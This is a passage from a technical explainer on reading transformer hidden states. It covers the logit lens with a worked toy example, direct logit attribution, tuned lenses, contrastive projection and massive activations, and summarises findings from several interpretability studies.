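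Either the last position or the average can work better, depending on the training. *M3DR* (2025), which trained a vision-language model to retrieve documents, reports a ranking score of 49.3 with the last position and 35.9 with the average. *Text2Token* (2025) found that its training method worked better with the last position, while an earlier method, LLM2Vec, worked better with the average. LLM2Vec removes the causal mask, so every position can draw on the whole text.

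Which readout works best also depends on the task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last position worked best for detecting environmental content, while max pooling worked best for social and governance content. Max pooling takes the largest value of each vector entry across all positions, so it preserves signals that appear in only a few tokens. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that, for text the model generated itself, averaging over the generated tokens beat any single position.

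With enough task-specific training, the difference may be small. Rastogi trained five kinds of classifier on the same 0.6-billion-parameter model and data. Some read a single position per question, others read the end of each answer option, and one averaged over the words of each question and option. All five scored between 81.3 and 82.0 percent on the kinds of data used in training. Using a 4-billion-parameter model instead added 4 points.

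## Decoding intermediate layers with the logit lens

The predictions discussed so far all come from the top row of the grid. The logit lens makes a prediction from any lower row by sending its hidden state straight to the model's final normalisation and unembedding. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. In the notation used here, the reading at position t after layer ℓ is:

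softmax(W_U · norm(h(t, ℓ)))

This is the model's output formula with ℓ in place of L, so at the top layer the lens returns the model's actual prediction. Readings at position t concern token t + 1 at every depth. To see how the prediction after "The capital of France is" develops, one reads column 5 from bottom to top:

1. Run the prompt through the model once and save h(5, ℓ) for every layer ℓ.
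2. Apply the model's final normalisation to each saved state. The learned gain and offset are those of the final normalisation, but the mean and standard deviation come from the saved state itself.
3. Multiply each result by W_U to get the logits.
4. Apply softmax if probabilities are needed. For a ranking, the logits are enough.
5. Compare the layers, for instance by listing each one's top token.

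The logit lens needs no training. Researchers often apply it to all positions at once and, as Lincroft and colleagues describe, show the results as a heatmap. Each cell gives the top token for one layer and position, plus a number such as its probability or rank. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) provides a toolkit that does this for Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models.

### A worked example

Take a model with a width of 2, three layers and a vocabulary of three tokens. The rows of its unembedding are (4, 0) for "Paris", (3, 2) for "Lyon" and (0, 3) for "the". The final normalisation is RMSNorm with a gain of 1, so it only divides the state by its root mean square (RMS). At the last position, the layers build up this residual stream:

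| Depth | Update added | Hidden state | RMS | Normalised state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | – | (−1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| Layer 1 | (2, 6) | (1, 7) | 5 | (0.2, 1.4) |
| Layer 2 | (4, −2) | (5, 5) | 5 | (1, 1) |
| Layer 3 | (9, −3) | (14, 2) | 10 | (1.4, 0.2) |

After layer 1, for example, the logit of "Lyon" is 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.4 = 3.4. The full readings are:

| Depth | Logits (Paris, Lyon, the) | Probabilities in percent | Rank of "Paris" | KL divergence |
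|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −4, −1, 3 | 0.1, 1.8, 98.1 | 3 | 5.57 |
| Layer 1 | 0.8, 3.4, 4.2 | 2.3, 30.3, 67.4 | 3 | 2.47 |
| Layer 2 | 4, 5, 3 | 24.5, 66.5, 9.0 | 2 | 0.53 |
| Layer 3 | 5.6, 4.6, 0.6 | 72.7, 26.8, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The top prediction changes from "the" to "Lyon" to "Paris". The last column compares each layer's whole distribution with the final one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the sum, over all tokens, of the final probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the final probability to the layer's probability. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

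### What the normalisation does

Without normalisation, the layer 3 logits in this example would be 56, 46 and 6, and "Paris" would get a probability of more than 99.99 percent instead of 72.7 percent. The order of the tokens would stay the same, because normalisation divides all the logits by the same positive number, the RMS. But a real model also has a learned gain for each entry of the vector, which can change the order. With a gain of (2, 0.5), the normalised state after layer 2 would be (2, 0.5) and the logits 8, 7 and 1.5, so "Paris" would already be ahead, while a readout that left out the gain would still put "Lyon" first.

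The length of the hidden state also varies between positions. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the length at the first position jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, making it close to ten times the length at other positions. Without normalisation, the logit lens would make the model look far more certain at the first position than elsewhere, whatever it predicted there.

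Published versions of the logit lens differ in whether and how they normalise the states. nostalgebraist's original plots used normalisation without the learned gain and offset. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, applies the normalisation from the attention or MLP step that the state enters next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the formula without normalisation. The model's final normalisation is the natural choice because training fits the unembedding to its output, as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) point out in *The Hard Decision Layer*.

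### Why the readings can make sense

The top state is the state after layer ℓ plus the updates from all later layers. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* that the lens in effect sets those updates to zero. A reading of "Lyon" after layer 2 therefore means that the model would output "Lyon" if layer 3 added nothing.

These readings make sense only if the middle layers use roughly the same directions for the same tokens as the top layer does. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why they might. The first is the residual connection. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a layer with a small output leaves the vector almost unchanged, and directions keep their meaning unless training favors changing them. The second is weight decay, a common training penalty on the squares of the weights. A squared penalty is 16 for one change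 of size 4 but only 4 in total for four changes of size 1, so the model tends to spread a computation over many layers in small steps.

nostalgebraist wasn't fully satisfied with this explanation, which suggests a gradual transition from input to output, whereas the input token mostly vanished from the readings after the first layer.

The architecture does not guarantee that layers share a set of directions. nostalgebraist imagines a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates the vector at each layer before doing anything else. This model would lose no information and make the same predictions, but the lens would decode its intermediate states into gibberish.

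For example, suppose layer 2 of the toy model stores its result rotated by 90 degrees, as (−5, 5) instead of (5, 5). The lens would then give "the" a probability of 98.1 percent, the same as it gives for the embedding. If layer 3 adds (19, −3) instead of (9, −3), the final state is still (14, 2) and the model still answers "Paris". The rotation makes both updates longer, and larger updates usually need larger weights, so weight decay discourages the rotation but does not rule it out. In practice, the lens works badly on some models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

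Training also affects how early the lens can read a model's answer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to answer questions about family relations. When they updated all the weights, the answers became readable at much earlier layers, particularly in larger models. When they made only small, low-rank changes to the attention weights, the answers became readable at about the same layer as before. An answer that first appears at layer 20 may therefore have been present earlier in a form that the unembedding can't read.

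### Splitting the final logit

The lens gives the state of the prediction at each depth. *Direct logit attribution*, the split that Ferrando and colleagues use, instead gives each component's share of the final logit. With RMSNorm, the contribution of a component with output c to the logit of token v is:

w_v · (g ⊙ c) / RMS(h(t, L))

Here w_v is the token's row in W_U, g is the gain of the final normalisation, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. LayerNorm also requires subtracting the mean of c, dividing by the standard deviation of the top state, and counting the offset as a separate term.

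In the toy model the RMS of the top state is 10, so layer 2's update of (4, −2) contributes 4 × 4 / 10 = 1.6 to "Paris". The other contributions follow in the same way:

| Component | Paris | Lyon | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Layer 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Layer 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Layer 3 | 3.6 | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Final logit | 5.6 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

The same calculation works for parts of a layer. Suppose layer 3's update is the sum of (7, −1) from an attention head and (2, −2) from the MLP. The head contributes 2.8 to "Paris" and the MLP 0.8. The head's output is itself a weighted sum over the columns it attends to, so we can divide its 2.8 further, perhaps into 2.4 from the column of "France" and 0.4 from the rest. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to compare how much two parts of a prompt contribute to the first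 token of the reply.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applied the logit lens to instructions that tell a model to avoid a certain word. In the last layers, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit, but the MLPs raised it in every late layer, whether or not the model avoided the word.

The split treats the final scaling as a fixed number. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains that this makes the normalisation linear without changing the result of the actual run. The assumption matters when estimating the effect of removing a component, because removal can change the scaling. Removing layer 3's update from the toy model leaves (5, 5) and lowers the RMS from 10 to 5. The logit of "Paris" then falls from 5.6 to 4, a drop of 1.6, although layer 3's contribution in the table is 3.6.

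Errors of this size also occur in real models. Baroni and colleagues compared each attention head's attribution with the effect of subtracting the head's output at the end, using GPT-2 Small and 1,000 texts. On average, the two differed by 49 percent of the average size of that effect. They also fine-tuned a version of the model that uses a fixed number instead of the standard deviation, and the error in that version was zero.

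Even an exact figure would cover only the direct path from a component to the output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that later attention heads may amplify or cancel what a head wrote. It also notes that a later MLP may turn the head's output into something that favours the answer, so the head can get no credit even though the answer depends on it.

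*IG-Lens* (2026) emphasises that contributions to logits are not contributions to probabilities. In the toy model, layer 1 adds 0.8 to the logit for "Paris" but 1.8 to the logit for each of the other two tokens, so it makes "Paris" less likely relative to both even though its contribution is positive. Differences between logits are therefore more informative than single logits.

### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

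In 2020, nostalgebraist took the first logit lens readings from the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. nostalgebraist ran the model on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract and printed the top guess for each layer and position. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave guesses with the right part of speech or style, and layers after those gave better guesses, though some positions skipped a stage.

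Many of the early predictions were wrong but plausible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer decoded to "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and the model's final prediction was the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an intermediate layer decoded to "million" and the final prediction was a comma, while the text continued with "billion". The lens tracked the model's prediction to the end in both cases, even though the second prediction was wrong.

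The top guess at each layer doesn't show how highly other tokens rank, so nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the model's final choice. By the middle layers, this token was usually near the top of the 50,257 candidates, even when it wasn't yet first. The KL divergence to the final output also fell fairly smoothly after the first layer. A reader of the post pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance, so a smooth curve doesn't mean that the state approaches the final output in even steps.

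Copying looked different in a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the word ranked poorly until the last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, since a simple rule of continuing the repetition would have been enough. The model must have stored the information somewhere, and it probably reached the position of "say" only in the late layers. In another, highly repetitive text, the upper half of the network picked up the pattern, but the lower half showed no sign of it even after several repetitions.

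These were individual examples from one model family, and the post presented them that way. They did establish that the final answer often appears well before the top layer and that how early it appears depends on the text, and later work has had to deal with both findings.

### When the final answer reaches the top

A token can rank first at one layer and lose its place at the next, so studies need to specify what they measure. Some record the first layer at which the final answer ranks first. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses a stricter measure called settling depth, which is the earliest layer at which the final answer ranks first and stays first in every later layer.

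*Darkness Visible* (2026) measured something different again, namely how often a layer's top guess was the token that actually came next. For a 12-layer model and 204,800 tokens of text, the rates were:

| After layer | 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct top guesses, percent | 3.0 | 5.9 | 10.8 | 22.7 | 29.5 | 39.0 |

More than half of the final accuracy appeared in the last four layers, but individual tokens differed widely from this average. "Lincoln" was the top guess after "Abraham" from the first layer, while "second", in a sentence about the speed of light, became the top guess only in the last layer.

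Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, grouped such differences by type of word. In two 32-layer models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first ranked top around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. The study used the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer, so these depths are not directly comparable with those from the plain logit lens.

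For facts whose answer takes three tokens, the first token appeared around layer 27 in Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. This fits the idea that "New" is the hardest part of "New York City" to predict. Once "New" is in the input, the later tokens take much less computation to predict.

The logit lens also works on models that take speech as input. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measured how often the lens's top three tokens at the last position included the token the model finally predicted. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the share reached 40 percent in the middle layers and approached 100 percent after layer 21. For Kimi-Audio, it was zero before layer 19 and rose steeply from layer 21.

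Curth and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task by using prompts that described a chain of 2 to 10 family relations. Each prompt ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so that the next token had to be the answer. In models from five model families, with up to 14 billion parameters, words for family relations became readable about two thirds of the way through the layers. In several of the larger models, accuracy began to rise some layers earlier for short chains than for long ones, but most smaller models showed no such order.

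In almost all the models, the probability of family words then fell in the final layers. The drop was largest in Phi-4-Reasoning. On chains of 10 relations, its intermediate readings were up to 50 percent correct, but its output was correct only 10 percent of the time and often began with a row of underscores. The final layers therefore changed some answers that were already correct. The researchers suspect that the missing chat template was partly to blame, since this model's training had prepared it for certain formats.

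### Claims of a fixed decision layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal make a stronger claim, that each model has one layer where it commits to an answer. They gave four models multiple-choice questions from four datasets, with 100 questions per dataset and four options each, and used the lens to rank the letters A to D at the last position. Their "hard decision layer" is the layer with the largest improvement in the average rank of the letter that the model finally chooses. On the CommonsenseQA dataset, the readings were correct this often:

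| Model | Decision layer | Before it | After it | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. The change is striking for Qwen, and it occurs at the same layer on all four datasets, after fine-tuning, and with three or five options instead of four.

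The other models support the claim less well. Some layer always meets the definition, because any series of readings has a largest improvement somewhere. If a model committed to an answer at that layer, little should change afterwards, but Llama gained another 17 points on this dataset. On MMLU-Pro, the letter that Llama finally chose was not always ranked first at the decision layer, where its average rank was 1.97. The layer was not entirely fixed either, as it moved from 18 to 23 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Even Qwen depended on its later layers when the options had Roman numerals instead of letters, with accuracy rising from 57 percent after layer 25 to 77 percent at the final layer.

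The lens also can't distinguish choosing an answer from translating it into a letter. If a model had selected "a library" at layer 15 and converted it to its label at layer 25, the readings for A to D would change abruptly at layer 25. The researchers acknowledge that they tracked only the standard labels, not other forms of the same answer. Their finding is best described as the layer at which the answer's label becomes readable. For Qwen, at least, the label becomes readable quickly and at a stable depth.

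### Models that reuse their layers

Depth-recurrent models, also called looped transformers, run the same layers several times before they produce a token. In Huginn-3.5B, two opening blocks feed a loop of four blocks, and two closing blocks, the coda, turn the result into a prediction. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, ran the loop 16 times, for a total of 68 blocks, and read the last position after each block.

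On 100 arithmetic questions, the rank of the final answer jumped up and down with every pass through the loop, with none of the gradual convergence that nostalgebraist had seen in GPT-2. Many of the top tokens were numbers after the first three blocks of the loop, but after the fourth they were words like "unity" and "friendships".

However, the fourth block's state did yield numbers when the researchers passed it through the coda before unembedding it. The top tokens were 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. The pattern was reversed for the first block, where the logit lens gave numbers and the coda gave general words such as "answer". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth block differs because its output has to work as input to both the next pass and the coda. This trained model comes close to the case nostalgebraist imagined.

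The researchers also looked for hidden step-by-step reasoning. In a problem like 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in steps should show 6 before 7. On 67 questions that the model answered correctly, both numbers rose in the ranking together during the early passes, and the final answer ranked above the intermediate one for most of that time. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of hidden steps, but noted that their methods might miss them. This negative result is weak because the readings depended so much on the block and the decoder.

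### Readable does not mean used

A readable word is evidence that the state represents something about that word, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the method correlational for this reason. Lincroft and colleagues describe two ways it can mislead: later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and the information they do rely on may never rank first.

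In the toy model, the lens reading is "Lyon" before layer 3. Layer 3 might use the information in the state that favours French cities to compute the capital, or it might add the same update whatever layer 2 had written. The hidden states, and so the lens readings, would be identical in both cases.

The logit lens is usually defended as a way to find candidates for an experiment, which can then test whether the model uses them by editing the hidden states. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) did both in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, using small looped transformers that follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. In one of these models, decoding the answer position with the lens gave the correct intermediate entity on every pass, even for chains longer than any in training. The researchers then replaced the state at that position with one from another example. The model applied the original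 example's next relation to the other example's entity with high accuracy, so it was using the entity information that the lens had read.

A second experiment on the same model shows why the edit is necessary. Liang and colleagues replaced the state of a relation the model was about to use with the state of the same relation two passes later, after the model had used it. Far outside the training range, this swap reduced the share of correct steps from 93.8 to 9.4 percent. Adding back a single direction, the average difference between unused and used states, restored the share to 93.8 percent. The input tokens were the same throughout, so whether the model used the relation depended on a part of the state that marks the relation as still to be processed.

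## What one position's hidden state contains at each depth

One hidden state can hold three kinds of content at once: the current token, a prediction of the next token, and information that matters little for that prediction but is useful to a later column. In "The capital of France is", column 4 holds the token "France" and the prediction of "is". It might also combine "capital" with "France", which would help column 5 produce "Paris". All three kinds of content share the same d numbers, and any single readout shows only part of that content.

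### Measuring each kind of content

The logit lens can test for a position's own token as well as for the next one. In models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the lens usually returns the input token at the lowest layers. The rank of that token at higher layers indicates how much of its original embedding remains.

A linear probe can find tokens stored in other forms. It is a learned matrix that turns a hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and it is trained to predict a particular token. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained such probes on every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each probe had one of five targets: one of the three preceding tokens, the position's own token, or the next token.

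The researchers then ran the probes on 5,063 factual prompts that Llama 2 completed correctly. At the last token of a subject's name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for that token and the ones before it dropped sharply in the early layers. Other positions, including "Star", showed no such drop. The last tokens of ordinary words that the tokeniser had split showed the same drop as the last tokens of names.

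Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the separate pieces with a representation of the whole name or word. To test this, they used the size of the drop to divide Wikipedia articles into units. In Llama 2, 44.9 percent of the multi-token units they recovered were words or names, but the method missed most multi-token words. In Llama 3 the figure was only 5 percent, although some of the other units were set phrases or pieces of code. The evidence for the drop is clearer than the evidence for this explanation. A failing probe also doesn't prove the information is gone, since the model may have stored it in a form the probe never learned.

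Information for later positions is harder to measure because it could be anything a later prediction might need. A researcher has to guess what it is, then test the guess by training a probe for it, comparing prompts that differ in it, or editing the state and checking whether later outputs change.

### Whether the input token disappears

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist found that the input token mostly disappeared from GPT-2's readings after the first layer, and concluded that the model discards its inputs almost immediately.

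An addendum to the post weakened this claim. The original plots compared each layer only with the final output, but a layer can move much closer to the output without moving equally far from the input. When nostalgebraist compared the layers with the input, the jump after the first layer remained but was much smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, whereas a random token would rank around 25,000 on average.

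How well a token was preserved depended on its context. Three commas in the same passage had very different ranks. In the text that repeats "when people say plasma", the first "plasma" stayed unusually readable, which may help GPT-2 copy the word later. "G" and "PT" in the first mention of "GPT" were not well preserved, which counts against nostalgebraist's guess that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens.

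*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token is often the input token in more than half the layers.

Early and middle layers can contain information about the next token that the plain logit lens misses. Lombardo and colleagues compared the plain lens with one that learns a correction for each layer, in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. They report that after layer 1, the trained lens ranked the model's final prediction first about 20 to 33 percent of the time. The plain lens did so about 1 percent of the time in the early layers. In the middle layers, the trained lens reached about 56 percent, compared with 3 to 10 percent for the plain lens.

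When a trained lens decodes the next token after layer 1, the state may contain only the current token, and the lens may have learned what usually follows it. For example, a learned map can turn a state that contains only "Barack" into "Obama". The increase in the lens's success in the middle layers is better evidence that the model itself has made progress on the prediction.

### The causal shift

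Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, looked for the depth at which a state stops resembling its input token and starts resembling the next one. They used three measures:

- **Decoding matches** count how often the logit lens has the input token, or the text's actual next token, among its top five.
- **Cosine similarity** compares the direction of the hidden state with the embeddings of the same two tokens.
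- **Projection** places the state on the line between the two embeddings, with 0 at the input token and 1 at the next token.

With a for the input token's embedding, b for the next token's and h for the hidden state, the projection is:

((h − a) · (b − a)) / |b − a|²

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, decoding matches counted over 1,000 sequences of Wikipedia text switched from the input to the output at around layer 17, about two thirds of the way up. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern on the two continuous measures, though at different depths.

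Here is part of their example from an article on the Fourier transform, with each column showing what the lens returned at one position:

| Layers | musical | chord | into | of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | musical | chord | into, start token | of, start token |
| 7–9 | musical | chord | AnchorStyles, These | lenker |
| 11 | musical | itself | AddTagHelper | BoxDecoration |
| 14–17 | musical | itself | Thefe, lenker | lenker, various |
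| 18–20 | musical | into | individual, separate | various |
| 21–26 | instrument | into | its | various, its, the |
| Actual next token | chord | into | the | its |

Hidden states at different positions change at different depths. "Musical" still decodes to itself at layer 20, while "of" is unreadable by layer 7. The final prediction after "musical" is "instrument", a sensible guess that counts as a miss because the text continues with "chord". The next-token match rate therefore also depends on how well the model predicts the text.

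Values near the middle of the projection are ambiguous. If a = (2, 0, 0) and b = (0, 2, 0), the state (1, 1, 0), an even mixture of the two, gives 0.5, and so does (0, 0, 5), which is orthogonal to both. A value of 0.5 could therefore mean that a layer holds both tokens or that its content lies in some other direction. The strange words in the middle of the table make the second reading plausible for many positions.

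Lys and colleagues regard the input token's persistence as interference. The residual connection keeps carrying it upwards although the model has to output a different token. Their remedy is to shrink the old state before adding a layer's output:

new state = α · old state + layer output

An ordinary transformer has α = 1. Setting α to 0 would remove the residual connection, which made training worse, so they used values in between. They trained 12-layer models of 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and tried shrinking the state at one layer at a time. They also trained a version that learned where to shrink it. The table gives the ordinary model's benchmark scores, where higher is better, and the points that each change added:

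| Benchmark | Ordinary model | Gain with a fixed layer | Gain with a learned layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | 28.46 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| LAMBADA | 32.99 | +0.39 | +0.53 |
| OpenWebText | 34.74 | +0.10 | +0.76 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.87 | +0.11 | +0.32 |

The largest gain is 0.76 points, and the researchers don't report how much results vary across training runs. The best layers also don't fit the explanation well. Among the fixed choices, shrinking the state at the first layer worked best, while the learned version converged on the last. If the benefit came from removing the input token once the model no longer needed it, the best layer would probably be near the shift, about two thirds of the way up in Gemma. The change may well help small models for some other reason.

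It also isn't clear that removing the input token would help a model. Later columns may need that token, as with "plasma", and can only get it from the states in the token's own column.

### Accounts of processing phases

Several groups divide the layers into phases. Curth and colleagues summarise two earlier proposals, one by Lad and colleagues (2024) and one by Queipo-de Llano and colleagues (2025). With the accounts by Gupta, Lys and Lombardo and their colleagues, that makes five:

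| Account | Phases from bottom to top |
|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | join tokens into words; build features; combine features into candidate predictions; suppress irrelevant features |
| Queipo-de Llano and colleagues | mix in context; compress; refine for the task |
| Gupta and colleagues | guess common tokens; refine the guess using context |
| Lys and colleagues | resemble the input token; resemble neither token; resemble the next token |
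| Lombardo and colleagues | collect candidates; narrow them down; make the winner readable |

These accounts mostly agree that early layers assemble the input and late layers prepare the output. They differ more about the middle layers, partly because they rely on different measurements. The middle layers that look like noise in Gemma's logit lens readings correspond roughly to the layers where Lombardo's trained lens improves most steadily, so a layer can be doing useful computation even when its logit lens readings are unintelligible.

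Lombardo and colleagues give the most precise boundaries. They found the directions in which the trained lens's learned correction was strongest at each layer, then measured how much these directions changed from one layer to the next. Neighbouring layers became more alike, stayed alike, and then diverged again near the top. These three phases took up on average 20, 59 and 21 percent of the depth. In deeper models, almost all the extra layers fell into the middle phase, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to models of every size.

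The boundaries are partly a product of the method, which places one breakpoint in each half of the network and so always produces two. The trained lens's accuracy rises smoothly across both. The researchers also say that their evidence is correlational, since they didn't edit any states to check what each phase does.

Studies differ on how much the upper layers do. Csordás and colleagues (2025), cited by Curth and colleagues, found that layers in the second half contribute much less to the residual stream than those in the first half. Lombardo's group found that updates grow with depth, by up to ten times in the last phase. Both findings can be true if Csordás and colleagues measured updates relative to the stream, which also grows. The size of an update is weak evidence of whether the prediction depends on it.

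### Contrastive projection

The readings so far mix everything in a state that happens to align with the unembedding. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, separates the contents by comparing two prompts. The method runs both through the model, subtracts one hidden state from the other at the same layer and position, and multiplies the difference by the unembedding:

difference in scores = W_U · (h₁ − h₂)

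The highest-scoring tokens indicate what the first state has more of, and the lowest-scoring ones indicate what the second has more of. Whatever the two states share cancels out. Tuomi skips the final normalisation, which made little difference to the top tokens.

In Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), the plain lens gives words such as "not", "made" and "more" at the end of both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Subtracting the "cold dog" hidden state from the "hot dog" one gives "delicious" and "flavor", and the reverse subtraction gives "grooming" and "Paw".

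To find material that a position stores for later, one has to cancel its own token and its prediction. Tuomi does this with "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is". At "Japan", both prompts have the same current token and both predict "is". One position later, the current token is still the same, but the predictions differ. The late layers give:

| Position read | Capital minus currency | Currency minus capital |
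|---|---|---|
| Japan | Location, capitals, city | currencies, denomination, exchanges |
| is | Tokyo, London, Paris, Beijing | yen, dollar, yuan |

At "Japan", the plain lens shows "is" for both prompts. The subtraction shows that the state also contains information about which property of Japan the sentence concerns. At "is", the same subtraction mostly returns candidate answers, because the predictions no longer cancel.

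Both prompts have "is" as their top prediction at "Japan", but they may give different probabilities to other continuations, so some of the place and money words could be part of the next-token prediction. The subtraction also doesn't show that column 5 uses the information in column 4, which would require editing the hidden state to test.

When two prompts are compared by subtracting their hidden states, they have to end in the same token, because the early layers respond strongly to the current token. Tuomi compared a prompt about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture. When both ended in "dull", the difference between their hidden states at layer 4 already gave "novels" and "literary" on one side and "seminar" on the other. When one ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", which mean almost the same thing, the difference was about ten times as long at layer 1, and word endings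 such as "ers" and "ly" dominated the readings. The novel and the lecture then became readable only in the last few layers.

A difference also contains everything else that separates the prompts. Tuomi broke the hot dog contrast into three directions: edibility, being a pet, and temperature. All three were clearly present at layer 20. Tuomi then moved the state of the cold dog prompt along each direction and measured the share of food words among predicted food and animal words:

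| Change to the cold dog state | Share of food words |
|---|---|
| More edible | 3% |
| Less like a pet | 1% |
| Hotter | 0% |
| More edible and less like a pet | 98% |

Temperature was easy to read but had no effect on this choice, even in combination with the others. This is one prompt pair in one model, but it shows that a difference can be readable without affecting the model's choice.

A hidden state can contain information that is hard to read out as words. At "dog", the difference gave "fried" as the top word in an early layer of Phi-2, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B the best food word ranked 60th. Averaging the differences from five non-food dogs, such as "angry dog" and "old dog", raised it to 20th. Yet a linear probe trained on ordinary food and animal nouns classified Qwen's "hot dog" as food with a probability of 1.00.

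Even a top-ranked word may be there by chance, since every difference has to score highest on something. Tuomi uses a threshold for the squared cosine between the difference and a token's row in the unembedding:

2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V))

The threshold depends on the vocabulary size V and the model width d, and is 0.89 percent for Phi-2. "Delicious" passed at the position of "was" with 1.9 percent. "Fried" failed at the position of "dog" with 0.6 percent, even though it was first in the list.

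### The first position

The first position is a special case. At layer 8 of Phi-2, Tuomi measured a norm (vector length) of 941 for the first token's state and about 45 for the others.

A few enormous entries, called massive activations, account for this length. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the whole vocabulary of seven Llama and Qwen models. More than 98 percent of tokens produced massive activations when they came first in the sequence, but rarely elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them.

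The causal mask helps explain this. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and attention becomes a fixed linear map. This map pushes almost any token's state in the same direction. An early MLP responds very strongly to that direction, roughly in proportion to the square of the state's component along it. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 adds the enormous values and the MLP in layer 31 adds their negatives, so they persist through almost the whole model.

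Normalisation then hides the rest of the state. Take two first-position states with four entries each:

| | State | After dividing by the RMS |
|---|---|---|
| First token A | (1000, 500, 3, 1) | (1.789, 0.894, 0.005, 0.002) |
| First token B | (1000, 500, −2, 4) | (1.789, 0.894, −0.004, 0.007) |

The last two entries distinguish the tokens before normalisation, but afterwards the states are practically identical. Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities close to 1 between such states in Llama 2 7B. A logit lens reading from the middle layers should therefore give nearly the same words whatever the first token is. Those words reflect the massive activations rather than the token or its likely successor. If the tokeniser adds a start token, it takes the first position, so the first real word is easier to read.

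The first position also tends to be an attention sink: many heads give it a large share of their attention regardless of its meaning. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when none of the positions it can attend to is useful, and the nearly constant state at the first position provides a stable place to put the unneeded weight. An attention map with most of its weight on the first word is therefore poor evidence that the word matters to the prediction.

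Massive activations make sinks easy to form, but a model can have sinks without them. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation. Adding a second normalisation after each attention and MLP step reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of how common sinks are fell only from 46.0 to 44.7 percent. Perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8.

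For contrastive projection, even a trivial difference at the first position can spoil the reading at a later one. Tuomi changed "The" to "the" at the start of the cold dog prompt only. At layer 20, the best food word at "was" fell from rank 3 to rank 12, counting from zero. When both prompts began with "My grandmother said that", the top-ranked word was a food word. Putting the difference several tokens into the text, after an identical opening, is safer.

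### How far to trust particular words

Tuomi also tested whether the words would stay the same after retraining, using five versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random starting weights. Tuomi gave each version four contrasts: positive and negative sentiment, hot and cold, future and past, and French and Japanese.

The top ten words for the same contrast had an average overlap of 0.08 between versions, measured as the number of words in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of ten have an overlap of 0.05 if they share one word and 0.11 if they share two, so two versions typically had one or two words in common.

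The lists for the French side included "Alger" with "France", "Québec" or "Belgium", which are at least related. For positive sentiment, one version gave "capturing" and "relaxation" and another gave "tail" and "tails", and it would be easy to invent an explanation for either list.

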